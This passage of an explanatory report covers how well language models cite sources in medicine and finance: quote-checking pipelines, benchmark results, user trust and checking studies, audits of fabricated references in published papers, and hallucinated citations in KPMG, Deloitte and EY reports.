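- For an automated checker, the raw rate, the corrected rate, and the size and source of the hand-checked sample behind the correction.
- A confidence interval that treats repeated runs of a question as one case and includes the uncertainty in the checker's error rates.

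## Building systems that show their sources

One way to improve a model's citations is to give it a fixed set of documents, require an exact quote for each claim, and have a program check every quote before anyone reads the answer. Working from a known collection may help even without quotes. OpenEvidence, which reportedly uses such a collection, gave no hallucinated citations in the librarians' comparison.

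### From the question to a checked quote

Suppose the set contains *Orthopaedic Trauma*, the invented textbook, and the question is again how soon to operate on a broken hip. The system goes through five steps:

1. It selects the passages most likely to contain the answer. The builder has already split each document into sections and given each section an ID.
2. The model answers from those passages alone, or replies that they don't contain the answer.
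3. After each claim, the model copies out the words that support it and adds the section's ID. A program replaces the ID with the title, edition and page.
4. A program searches the section for the quoted words and rejects the citation if they aren't there.
5. A judge, either a person or a model, reads the claim and the quote and decides whether the quote is enough to establish the claim.

If the model cites page 612 for a claim about deaths and accurately quotes that page's sentence about patients going home sooner, the quote passes the fourth step but fails the fifth.

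| Step | Faults it removes | Faults that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Select passages | Fabricated documents, since a program can reject any ID outside the set | The wrong passages, or a set that lacks the right document |
| Answer from them | Some claims from memory | Details that the model adds from memory |
| Attach a quote and an ID | Vague citations and wrong titles, editions or years | Claims with no quote, and invented quotes |
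| Match the quote | Invented quotes and wrong pinpoints | Genuine quotes that don't support the claim |
| Test support | Misrepresented citations, if the judge is right | The judge's errors, and sources that are wrong or out of date |

The model may also have remembered the answer and then looked for a quote to match it. None of the steps detects that.

For the first step, Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose sections of clinical guidelines by reading a summary of about 250 characters for each. DeepSeek V4 Flash picked an average of 4.2 sections per question. Its picks included the section the question came from 91.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a standard keyword search that returned five sections. The model's real miss rate may be below 8%, since another section sometimes contains the same answer.

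The matching step needs to tolerate some differences between a quote and its source. Zhang and colleagues' program ignores differences in capital letters, spacing, dashes and reference numbers. It also accepts a quote with an ellipsis if the pieces occur in the section in the right order. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on questions about Canadian law, reports that the model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. A plain search would have classed such legitimate quotations as fabricated.

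But an ellipsis can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a page reads "Early surgery did not reduce deaths", the quote "Early surgery … reduce deaths" passes this kind of match. A quote can also stop just before an exception, so it makes sense to show the judge the surrounding sentences too.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn tables and figures into text, so a quote from a table can match that text even if the text differs from the guideline. The system in *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) avoids this by showing an image of the guideline page next to the answer.

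A builder can also prevent invented quotes instead of rejecting them afterwards. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) restricted two small models so that each new word in a quote had to continue a passage in the source. If an attempt failed, the system retried up to three times, and if those retries failed too, it replied that it couldn't answer from the documents. On one of the three question sets, retries failed around 40% of the time, even though the researchers had already removed questions whose documents contained no explicit evidence.

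The restriction also didn't make the models choose the right quote. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 43 for citing the right documents but only 17 for quoting the right words. The order of the documents seems to matter, as 81.8% of the citations on these questions were to the first two of the five documents supplied.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a more radical design, in which the system returns only passages copied from the documents. It writes no claims of its own that could misrepresent a source, but the reader has to work out the answer from the passages, which is most of the effort in an exam question about a particular patient.

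### How many claims survive the checks

In *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how many claims get through each stage. They used four American guidelines, on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a treatment with a patient. All 14 models received the same selected sections and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short exact quote after each claim.

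The percentages below are shares of all the claims each model made.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quote | Quote supports at least part | Quote supports all | Supported after a fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
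| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
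| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the models attached a genuine quote to at least 90% of their claims, so copying text accurately is no longer their main difficulty. The other three, all small models, left many claims without a genuine quote. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes were genuine, and it tended to add a summary without citations. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation counted for the three claims before it instead of just one, the share of its claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 83.5%.

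For the stronger models, most claims that fail do so at the last check, which tests whether the quotes fully support the claim. Claude Opus 5 had a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims but full support for only 37.1%. GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported 75.6% of its claims. It made about 2.4 claims per answer, so if the failures were independent, about half of its answers would contain at least one claim that the quotes didn't fully support.

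These figures come from one run. Over three runs, Claude Opus 5 averaged 41.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%. The percentages also depend on the judge. Among claims that had a genuine quote, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported by their quotes. Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, put these at 29.6% and 64.1%, which is still a large gap.

Every question had an answer in the guidelines, which made the test easier. The results therefore don't show how often a model attaches a quote to an answer that isn't in the documents.

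### Why the quotes fell short

Out of about 7,000 claims with a genuine quote, the judge found only two that the quote contradicted. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that had a genuine quote but lacked full support, 399 had partial support. Most of these claims contained a detail that the quote didn't cover. For example, the model advised telling a patient about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day from the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote included the dose and the purpose but not the 12th week.

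Other claims overstated the quoted source, for example by changing "should" to "must" or extending advice for diabetic patients to everybody. These errors are less common but probably more serious, since the quote covers the point but the claim changes its meaning.

Claim length explains a small part of the gap, because longer claims contain more details to support. About half of Claude Opus 5's claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. Reweighting Claude Opus 5's results to match GPT-5.4's mix of lengths raises its rate only from 37.8% to about 44%.

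The instructions may be another reason, since they asked for a "short" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotes became about a quarter longer. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3%, as it attached fewer genuine quotes. For a capable model, though, changing one line of the prompt is about the easiest improvement to make. Training a model to cite is riskier. In the test by Rakhmasari and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the judges' scores but lowered citation F1.

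Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the missing evidence was in the sections the models had read. When a claim's quote left out a detail, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash those sections and asked it to copy out text that supported the claim. A program then checked that the new quotes were genuine. Adding these quotes raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of the details missing from its original quotes seem to have been in the guidelines.

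The 85.1% may be slightly too high because no separate judge graded the new quotes. A builder could still use this search as a sixth step, to add a second quote before the reader sees the answer.

### MIRROR on an endocrinology exam

Zhang and colleagues wrote their own questions. In *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination*, Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues (2026) used a set of 120 multiple-choice questions that the Endocrine Society publishes for specialists preparing for their board exams. They tested MIRROR, a system from the company January AI that answers from a collection of guidelines, journal articles and major trials. Several of its components each propose an answer with evidence, and another chooses among them.

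MIRROR had no web access and got 87.5% of the questions right. GPT-5.2 got 74.6%, GPT-5 74.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.8%, all with web search. Endocrinologists who had used the questions for self-assessment averaged 62.3%.

A clinical reviewer who hadn't helped develop MIRROR then checked its citations for 60 questions chosen at random. For all 60, the reviewer found that the cited sources were in the collection, that MIRROR had quoted or paraphrased them accurately, and that they supported the chosen answer.

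That is a good result, but the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 6%. If 6% of all MIRROR's answers had a faulty citation, a sample of 60 would contain no such answers about 2.4% of the time (0.94 to the power of 60).

The first test was also easy to pass, because the developers chose the collection and a system that can cite only from it should almost never cite anything else. The other two tests are more informative, but they depend on one reviewer's judgement. MIRROR got 15 of the 120 questions wrong, so the sample probably included seven or eight wrong answers, and the reviewer passed the citations for those too. Either real sources can support a wrong answer, for example by supporting a general rule that doesn't fit the patient, or the reviewer was somewhat lenient.

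Hosseinian and colleagues compared the models' answers but didn't check the citations of GPT-5.2 or the other two comparison models, so their results can't show that a curated collection gives better citations than web search. They acknowledge that the collection may happen to suit this exam. Four of the six authors work for January AI and the other two advise it.

Their figures for the sources also contradict each other. They report that 74.2% of answers cited at least one guideline, but that a guideline was the highest-ranking source in only 41.7%. Guidelines rank highest in their system, so the two figures should be the same.

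### Giving a model the passage is not enough

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) tested an older model without the later checks. They gave Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, passages from public-domain medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer for each. Annotators with medical training compared the results with the passages and found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 items (19.7%).

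The annotators also gave 98.8% of the items the top score for relevance to general medical practice. Colelough and colleagues call this measure "plausibility" and conclude that a non-expert would find almost all of the content believable. The rating is only indirect evidence for that, since an item can be relevant without being convincing, but it shows that the faulty items weren't obviously off topic.

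The model was inventing questions as well as answering them, and the definition of hallucination included irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions, so the 19.7% isn't a rate of failed citations on an exam. Flags were much more common for list questions (367 flags on 855 items) and multiple-choice questions (289 on 904) than for true-or-false questions (107 on 897). The researchers' software had added wrong options to some of the list and multiple-choice questions, so some of those flags may concern a bad option rather than an unsupported answer.

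The study's human annotators spent an average of about two minutes on each judgement, which comes to 68 cents at $20 an hour. At that rate, checking three claims for each of 100 exam questions would take about ten hours and cost about $200. That is affordable for a single exam, but not for a service that answers thousands of questions a day.

### FinGround: checking claims about company accounts

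Exact quotes are less useful in finance, where many claims are calculated from other figures. A company's annual report may list revenue and costs without stating the gross margin (the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of what the company sold). "Gross margin was 62.4%" can then be correct even though that number doesn't appear in the report.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, deal with this by splitting an answer into single claims and checking each type differently.

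| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $42.3 billion | Compare the value, unit, period and company with a table cell |
| Temporal | Revenue fell in the third quarter of 2024 | Compare the period |
| Entity | Jane Smith is the chief financial officer | Compare the name and the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% in a year | Redo the arithmetic |
| Regulatory | A rule of the US markets regulator requires this | Look up the rule in a database |
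| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% | Choose one of 47 formulas, find the inputs in the tables and recalculate |

FinGround marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, then rewrites the contradicted and unverifiable claims and adds a citation to a paragraph or table cell. On three sets of questions about financial reports, an average of 4.1% of its claims were contradicted or unverifiable, 78% lower than the 18.7% for GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step.

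Part of that gain comes from finding better passages. On one of the sets, FinQA, GPT-4o's rate fell from 18.6% to 11.3% when it received the same passages as FinGround. FinGround's rate was 3.6%, and the 68% drop from 11.3% is the fairer measure of what the checking adds. The share of right answers rose much less, from 73.4% for GPT-4o with its original passages to 75.1% for FinGround.

FinGround's citations were also better than GPT-4o's. On FinanceBench's 150 questions, FinGround had a citation precision of 92.1% and a recall of 87.6%, compared with 68.4% and 54.2% for GPT-4o. However, Guo and colleagues compared FinGround only with old models, and they trained its checker on examples labelled by GPT-4o. The checker was three to four points less accurate on answers from two other companies' models.

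FinGround was weakest on numbers that are nearly right. In a test with 50 false values within 5% of the true one, it caught 71.4%. Plausible wrong options in an accounting exam tend to contain this kind of error. FinGround also introduced new errors into 4.1% of the claims it rewrote. In one example, it changed a false claim about a company's operating margin to an improvement of 1.2 percentage points, when the true figure was 1.1. Guo and colleagues offer a setting that removes faulty claims without rewriting them, which seems better when a person will check the answer anyway.

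Exam questions often provide their own figures, so a version for the CFA or CPA exams would have to take its inputs from the question as well as the documents. The formula and the accounting rule behind it would still need a source.

### Keeping the documents complete and current

When a system answers from a fixed set of documents, the set has to contain the answer and the system has to find it. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested the finding step with BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash a description of a patient and had it choose up to five of 354 articles by title. It found the right article for 97.3% of the questions about treatment but only 56.1% of those about diagnosis. Treatment questions usually name the disease, which the model has to work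 out for itself in diagnosis questions.

Bergamaschi and colleagues had a model judge score how well Gemini models' recommendations followed the reference work, though they didn't test citations. Gemini 3.8 Flash's recommendations fully agreed with the reference work in 83.1% of cases when the model had no documents, and in 96.2% when it had the relevant extract from the right article. Extracts worked better than whole articles for all seven models in the study, probably because whole articles also contain advice for other kinds of patient.

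Documents also go out of date quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the publisher revised 283 of the 354 American articles and changed the clinical advice in 140, or about 40% of the total. On questions about the changed advice, models that received the old article did worse than models that received nothing. Those that received the new one did 15 points better on average. Giving models an article for the wrong region also made their answers worse on balance.

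Neither the quote match nor the support test catches an outdated source, since an exact quote from the 2018 cholesterol guideline would pass both. Someone has to keep checking for new versions and corrections. A system tested on old exams also needs the old versions, with the dates when each applied.

Copyright limits what a builder can include. Many guidelines are free to read, but a company may still need permission to store them and display long extracts. Current textbooks usually require a licence. Colelough and colleagues avoided the problem by using public-domain books, which tend to be old and are a poor basis for treatment advice. Copyright also makes results harder to check. Hosseinian and colleagues couldn't publish the questions that MIRROR answered because the Endocrine Society owns them.

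Some questions have no answer in the documents. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) presents a test of clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, with answers from reports of single cases. A system limited to guidelines should decline to answer these. *ClinicBot* (2026) describes a system that declines to answer when the section it has chosen from a diabetes guideline doesn't contain enough evidence. But if it has chosen the wrong section, it will decline a question that the guideline does answer.

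Declining to answer also loses marks on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. A builder could instead let the model answer from memory, as long as the system labels the answer as having no source. The tester should then score sourced and unsourced answers separately, because a high overall score could hide that many answers had no source.

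## What happens when people trust a cited source in medicine and finance

Most people don't check every citation in an AI answer. They see that it has a source, then decide whether to believe the answer, look up the source or ask somebody else. Several experiments have measured how a citation affects that decision, but most tested ordinary adults or students on general questions. There is less evidence about doctors, and even less about accountants and investors.

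### How much trust a citation adds

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 adults from an online panel each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and each participant saw zero, one or five citations with every answer. Some got links that matched the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

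The average rating was 7.73 without a citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation added about 0.4 of a point, and four more made no significant difference. The effect is modest, since the ratings had a standard deviation of more than 2 points.

According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the main analysis, a citation raised trust by 0.39 of a point, but if it was random, the gain fell by 0.27, to about 0.13. The analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so all the results are less certain than they look.

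The researchers found even the matching links by searching Google for the text of the chatbot's finished answer. This is post-rationalization by design, and participants had no way of telling that the links weren't the chatbot's sources.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Showing the references to a randomly chosen group raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale.

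The researchers then replaced one reference in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by 0.02 of a point, which could easily be chance. People spent about six seconds longer on a question when the answer had references, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad ones. Because the researchers replaced only one link per answer, the result doesn't show how people would react to an answer whose sources were all invented.

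The effect also varied by topic. References clearly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in those about vaccines or universal healthcare, the two questions closest to medicine. Each topic had less data than the whole experiment, so a small effect on those two questions could have been missed.

### How often people look at the source

Both experiments measured self-reported trust. How people used the sources may matter more. Ding and colleagues recorded this, as did Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and Ouyang and Narechania (2026) in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*.

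| Study | Participants | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 adults who saw citations | Moving the mouse over a link | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 adults | Clicking a source | 22% to 28% of tasks with sources |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking it | Under 25% on all nine chatbots |

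These figures overstate how many people read a source. In the first study, moving the mouse over a link only displayed its address. In the third, ChatGPT had the most engagement of the nine chatbots, but participants clicked only about 12% of the time, even though the researchers had asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. Participants also rated most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. The third study is small (12 students) and dated (chatbots from mid-2025), but its results agree with the other two.

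A minority of people seem to do most of the checking. Kim and colleagues gave each participant four tasks with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in every task.

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. They had predicted this because they theorized that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The result could also mean that checking lowers trust, since some of the links were random. But participants who had checked a random link rated the chatbot's next few answers about as highly as before, so one bad citation apparently didn't make them more wary afterward.

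### When a source helps people catch an error

The main argument for citations, even imperfect ones, is that they give a doubtful reader somewhere to look. Without one, the reader has to find a source from scratch or rely on intuition. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives this argument some support.

They gave American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each participant saw an AI's answer before giving their own. The researchers varied whether the AI was right, whether it explained its answer, and whether three links followed. This is how often participants agreed with the AI:

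| The AI's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with an explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with an explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Exam answers typically come with an explanation, so the last row is the closest match. In that row, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points, but more than three quarters of participants still agreed.

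Sources could also make people more confident in wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though most of those answers were wrong.

The benefit probably depends on the quality of the links. The researchers had checked that every source was real and relevant, and most were accurate, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of seeing that the AI was wrong. Readers have the same chance when the AI cites a real source but misrepresents it. If the citation is fabricated, their only warning is that they can't find the source. A vague citation gives no such warning and may still make them trust the answer a little more.

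How the system presents the evidence matters too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 American adults checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation by another AI.

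| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| An AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% |

(The last column follows from the study's averages for accuracy and acceptance, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

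People worked fastest with the explanation, but they missed more than half of the errors. This was partly because the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so an AI told to look for faults might do better. The passages saved time without a significant loss of accuracy, which supports showing readers a source's exact words. They were less useful for lists and summaries, where the evidence was spread over the article and people with the full text did slightly better.

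General warnings seem to help less than sources do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people doubt, check and rely on AI answers. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, telling people where a system tends to fail worked better. A notice that page numbers are often wrong would be a specific warning of this kind.

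### Physicians and citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues, who built the dermatology assistant that answers from guidelines and a textbook, also tested how physicians use it. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, three of them still training as dermatologists. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly from collections of medical exam questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

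Their average score rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, physicians changed a wrong answer to the right one 110 times and a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. But the physician's opinion of the citations made a large difference when only one side, physician or assistant, had started with the right answer:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
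| The assistant was right and the physician wrong | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
| The assistant was wrong and the physician right | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers suggest that a source on the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the evidence needed to settle the question. Such a citation could do more harm than no citation, because the reader has checked it and found it satisfactory.

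This doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and the physicians rated them after seeing the answer. A more plausible wrong answer could both persuade a physician and make its citation look supportive. The study also had no comparison group without citations, and the estimate of 35% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%).

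The right-hand column is more encouraging and supports the argument for citations. When the passages were poor evidence, physicians almost always kept their correct answer. But they had to rate every passage before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A busy doctor would probably read less carefully.

The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge only the text. Readers ordinarily see the name first and may never see the text. The study therefore can't show how much a respected name increases trust, which is the main concern with a fabricated guideline citation.

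### From a false citation to a treatment or a published paper

Suppose a trainee revising for an orthopaedic exam reads in a model's answer that surgery for a broken hip can safely wait a week. The answer cites a real guideline, but the guideline doesn't contain that recommendation. This would affect a patient only if the trainee believed the claim, remembered it at work and acted on it, and no colleague or local protocol stopped them in time.

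The physician study is relevant to the first step. GPT-5's results on the orthopaedic exam suggest that trainees would see such citations fairly often, at least with older models.

Some evidence suggests that wrong AI outputs can affect treatment, though it does not involve citations. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians in the experiment gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI in general. They also judged the drug to be more effective for those patients, so their own experience seemed to confirm the error.

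None of these studies followed real patients, so they don't show whether a false citation has ever injured one. They show that the steps are possible, but not how often anyone completes all of them.

A false citation can also reach other doctors through a published paper if peer reviewers don't catch it. Some of the reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) couldn't find any guidance on how to check a manuscript's citations. Several had become concerned about false references only recently. They were also reluctant to leave the checking to AI because they weren't sure how reliable its judgements were.

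Once a paper is in print, later authors may build on it. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* documents a similar pattern for articles from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. Of 299 systematic reviews (studies that gather all the evidence on a question), 17 cited such articles three or more times. In January 2023, a US federal rule cited one of those 17 reviews when it added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks.

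The rule may still be right, since other good evidence may have supported it. A paper-mill article exists and contains numbers, so a reviewer can include its false results in a calculation. An invented reference has no results to include. It is more likely to appear as support for a sentence in the introduction or discussion, which a guideline writer might then repeat.

### How many published papers contain invented references

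Topaz and colleagues measured how often invented references get into print, in the audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives these rates:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

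The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million papers in an open archive of biomedical research. The researchers checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. In one urology paper, they classed 18 of the 30 references they checked as fabricated.

News reports often describe the increase as twelvefold, referring to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about four in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference grew about tenfold.

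Over the whole period, only one reference in about 24,000 was fabricated. A reference in a medical paper is far more likely to be to a real source that the paper misrepresents. Baethge and Jergas found that 17% of quotations were inaccurate.

The audit probably undercounted fabricated references. Practical Neurology lists as one of the audit's limitations that the researchers excluded references without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no genuine number, so many invented references may have been left out. The researchers also estimated how many of their system's flags were correct, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

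It is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. The rate was flat through 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024, which the researchers link to the spread of tools such as ChatGPT. The Decoder explains that a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, so AI-written text would appear with a delay. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a 200-day delay would explain a lag only until June 2023. Gradual adoption by authors would have to explain the remaining year, which is plausible, but the audit didn't measure it.

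The fabricated references also look like a language model's work. They fit the paper's topic, follow the correct format and name real researchers. But the researchers who ran the audit couldn't determine the cause, and they also mention paper mills, deliberate misconduct and changes in indexing as possible causes. Some of these overlap, since a paper mill can use a language model. AI is probably the main reason for the increase, given the increase's size and timing, but the audit gives no basis for estimating AI's share.

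The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is the most worrying result for guidelines because their writers rely on reviews. Topaz also told HealthDay that other papers were already citing some of the false references, and that a doctor or guideline developer has no way of knowing that such evidence doesn't exist. The second claim seems too strong, because a title search would usually reveal it. But few readers look up every reference in a review, and nothing on the page shows which ones to doubt.

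By the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. The researchers want journals to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers already in print. Editors would still have to look up the flagged references themselves.

### Reports by Deloitte, EY and KPMG

In finance and accounting, the best-known cases come from consultancy reports. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* describes GPTZero's investigation of an October 2025 KPMG report on customer experience and AI agents. GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources and that the other 40 had fake titles. It also judged that about half of the cited claims were false or misattributed.

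GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, so it benefits from publicity about such cases. Readers therefore have reason to check its examples, and can do so by looking up the references it criticized. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. City AM quotes no statement from KPMG that AI wrote the citations, but GPTZero blames citation errors on a language model KPMG used and suspects that nobody at the firm checked the citations before publication.

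"Fake title" is also a broader category than "fabricated". GPTZero includes titles that mix real sources together or heavily paraphrase one. Its examples cover several of the faults that a checker would record separately:

- The report credited a blogger's post about Transport for London to Transport for London itself. The post exists, so the citation is misdescribed.
- It cited a press release of 2019 from a Japanese railway company as evidence that companies use AI agents, a term that came into general use only in 2024. This citation is misrepresented.
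- It attributed to KPMG's own research the claim that 55% of chief executives put AI first among their investments. A KPMG survey from the same month gives 71%.

Trade publications and a Czech newspaper then repeated incorrect figures from the KPMG report, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited the report. An exam answer could now cite it for one of these figures and pass every check of that citation, because the report existed and contained the number. A checker would find the error only by following the report's own references.

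Two other large firms had similar trouble. Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government in October 2025 for a report with errors from the firm's use of AI. EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May 2026 over apparent AI hallucinations and fake footnotes.

These cases show that false references can get through the review procedures of large firms. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the three reports are not a random sample. The known consequences are a refund, two withdrawn reports and some embarrassment. KPMG's and EY's reports were marketing research, and an error in a company's accounts or in advice to an investor could do much more harm.

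The cases also support the argument for citations. GPTZero could expose the KPMG report because the report listed its sources. Without references, the same claims would have been just as wrong and much harder to challenge. But GPTZero checked the report only after KPMG had published it and others had repeated it.

### Who can check, and how soon an error shows

The people harmed by a false citation often have trouble detecting it. A patient can open a free guideline and see that it doesn't contain the cited recommendation, but it takes a clinician to decide whether a real recommendation applies to someone with three other illnesses. Similarly, a client can look up a tax provision but may need an accountant to tell whether it covers their company.

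Investors may find it hard to judge advice even when they see the results of their choices. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), an AI adviser that considered a person's preferences led to better decisions than one that didn't, but participants couldn't tell which was better. Although the study didn't examine citations, it suggests that a client's satisfaction is weak evidence of sound advice, just as the students' satisfaction with chatbots was weak evidence of good references.

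An error is likely to be found sooner when someone has a reason to look for it. A tax authority may question a deduction that rests on a provision it can't find. In medicine, an error is often hard to detect from the outcome, because patients get better or worse for many reasons. A doctor who follows wrong advice to delay an operation may see the first few patients recover well and conclude that the advice was right.

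In much of finance, bad citations come to light no faster than in medicine. A share can rise after a poorly sourced recommendation, and the client then has no reason to read the footnotes. KPMG's report stayed online for more than six months, although anyone could have looked up its references.

### Who answers for the error

In accounting, professionals remain responsible for the AI answers they rely on. CPA Ontario, which regulates accountants in the Canadian province, illustrates this with an invented case in *CPAs and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Richard, an accountant at a steel company, uses an AI tool to summarize changes in Canadian and American tax rules. The tool refers to a line in the US tax code that doesn't exist, and Richard relies on the summary for the company's filing. The company pays a large fine, and Richard has to appear before the professional conduct committee.

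The regulator applies the same rules to AI as to any other software. Richard had to verify the tool's output and make sure the company had a procedure for catching its errors. In citation-checking terms, he failed to look up whether the article existed, which would have taken a few minutes.

CFA Institute's Standard V(A) requires investment analysts to have a reasonable and adequate basis, supported by appropriate research, for any investment recommendation. An analyst who cites a report without opening it would find it hard to show that they had such a basis, whether the reference came from a model or a colleague.

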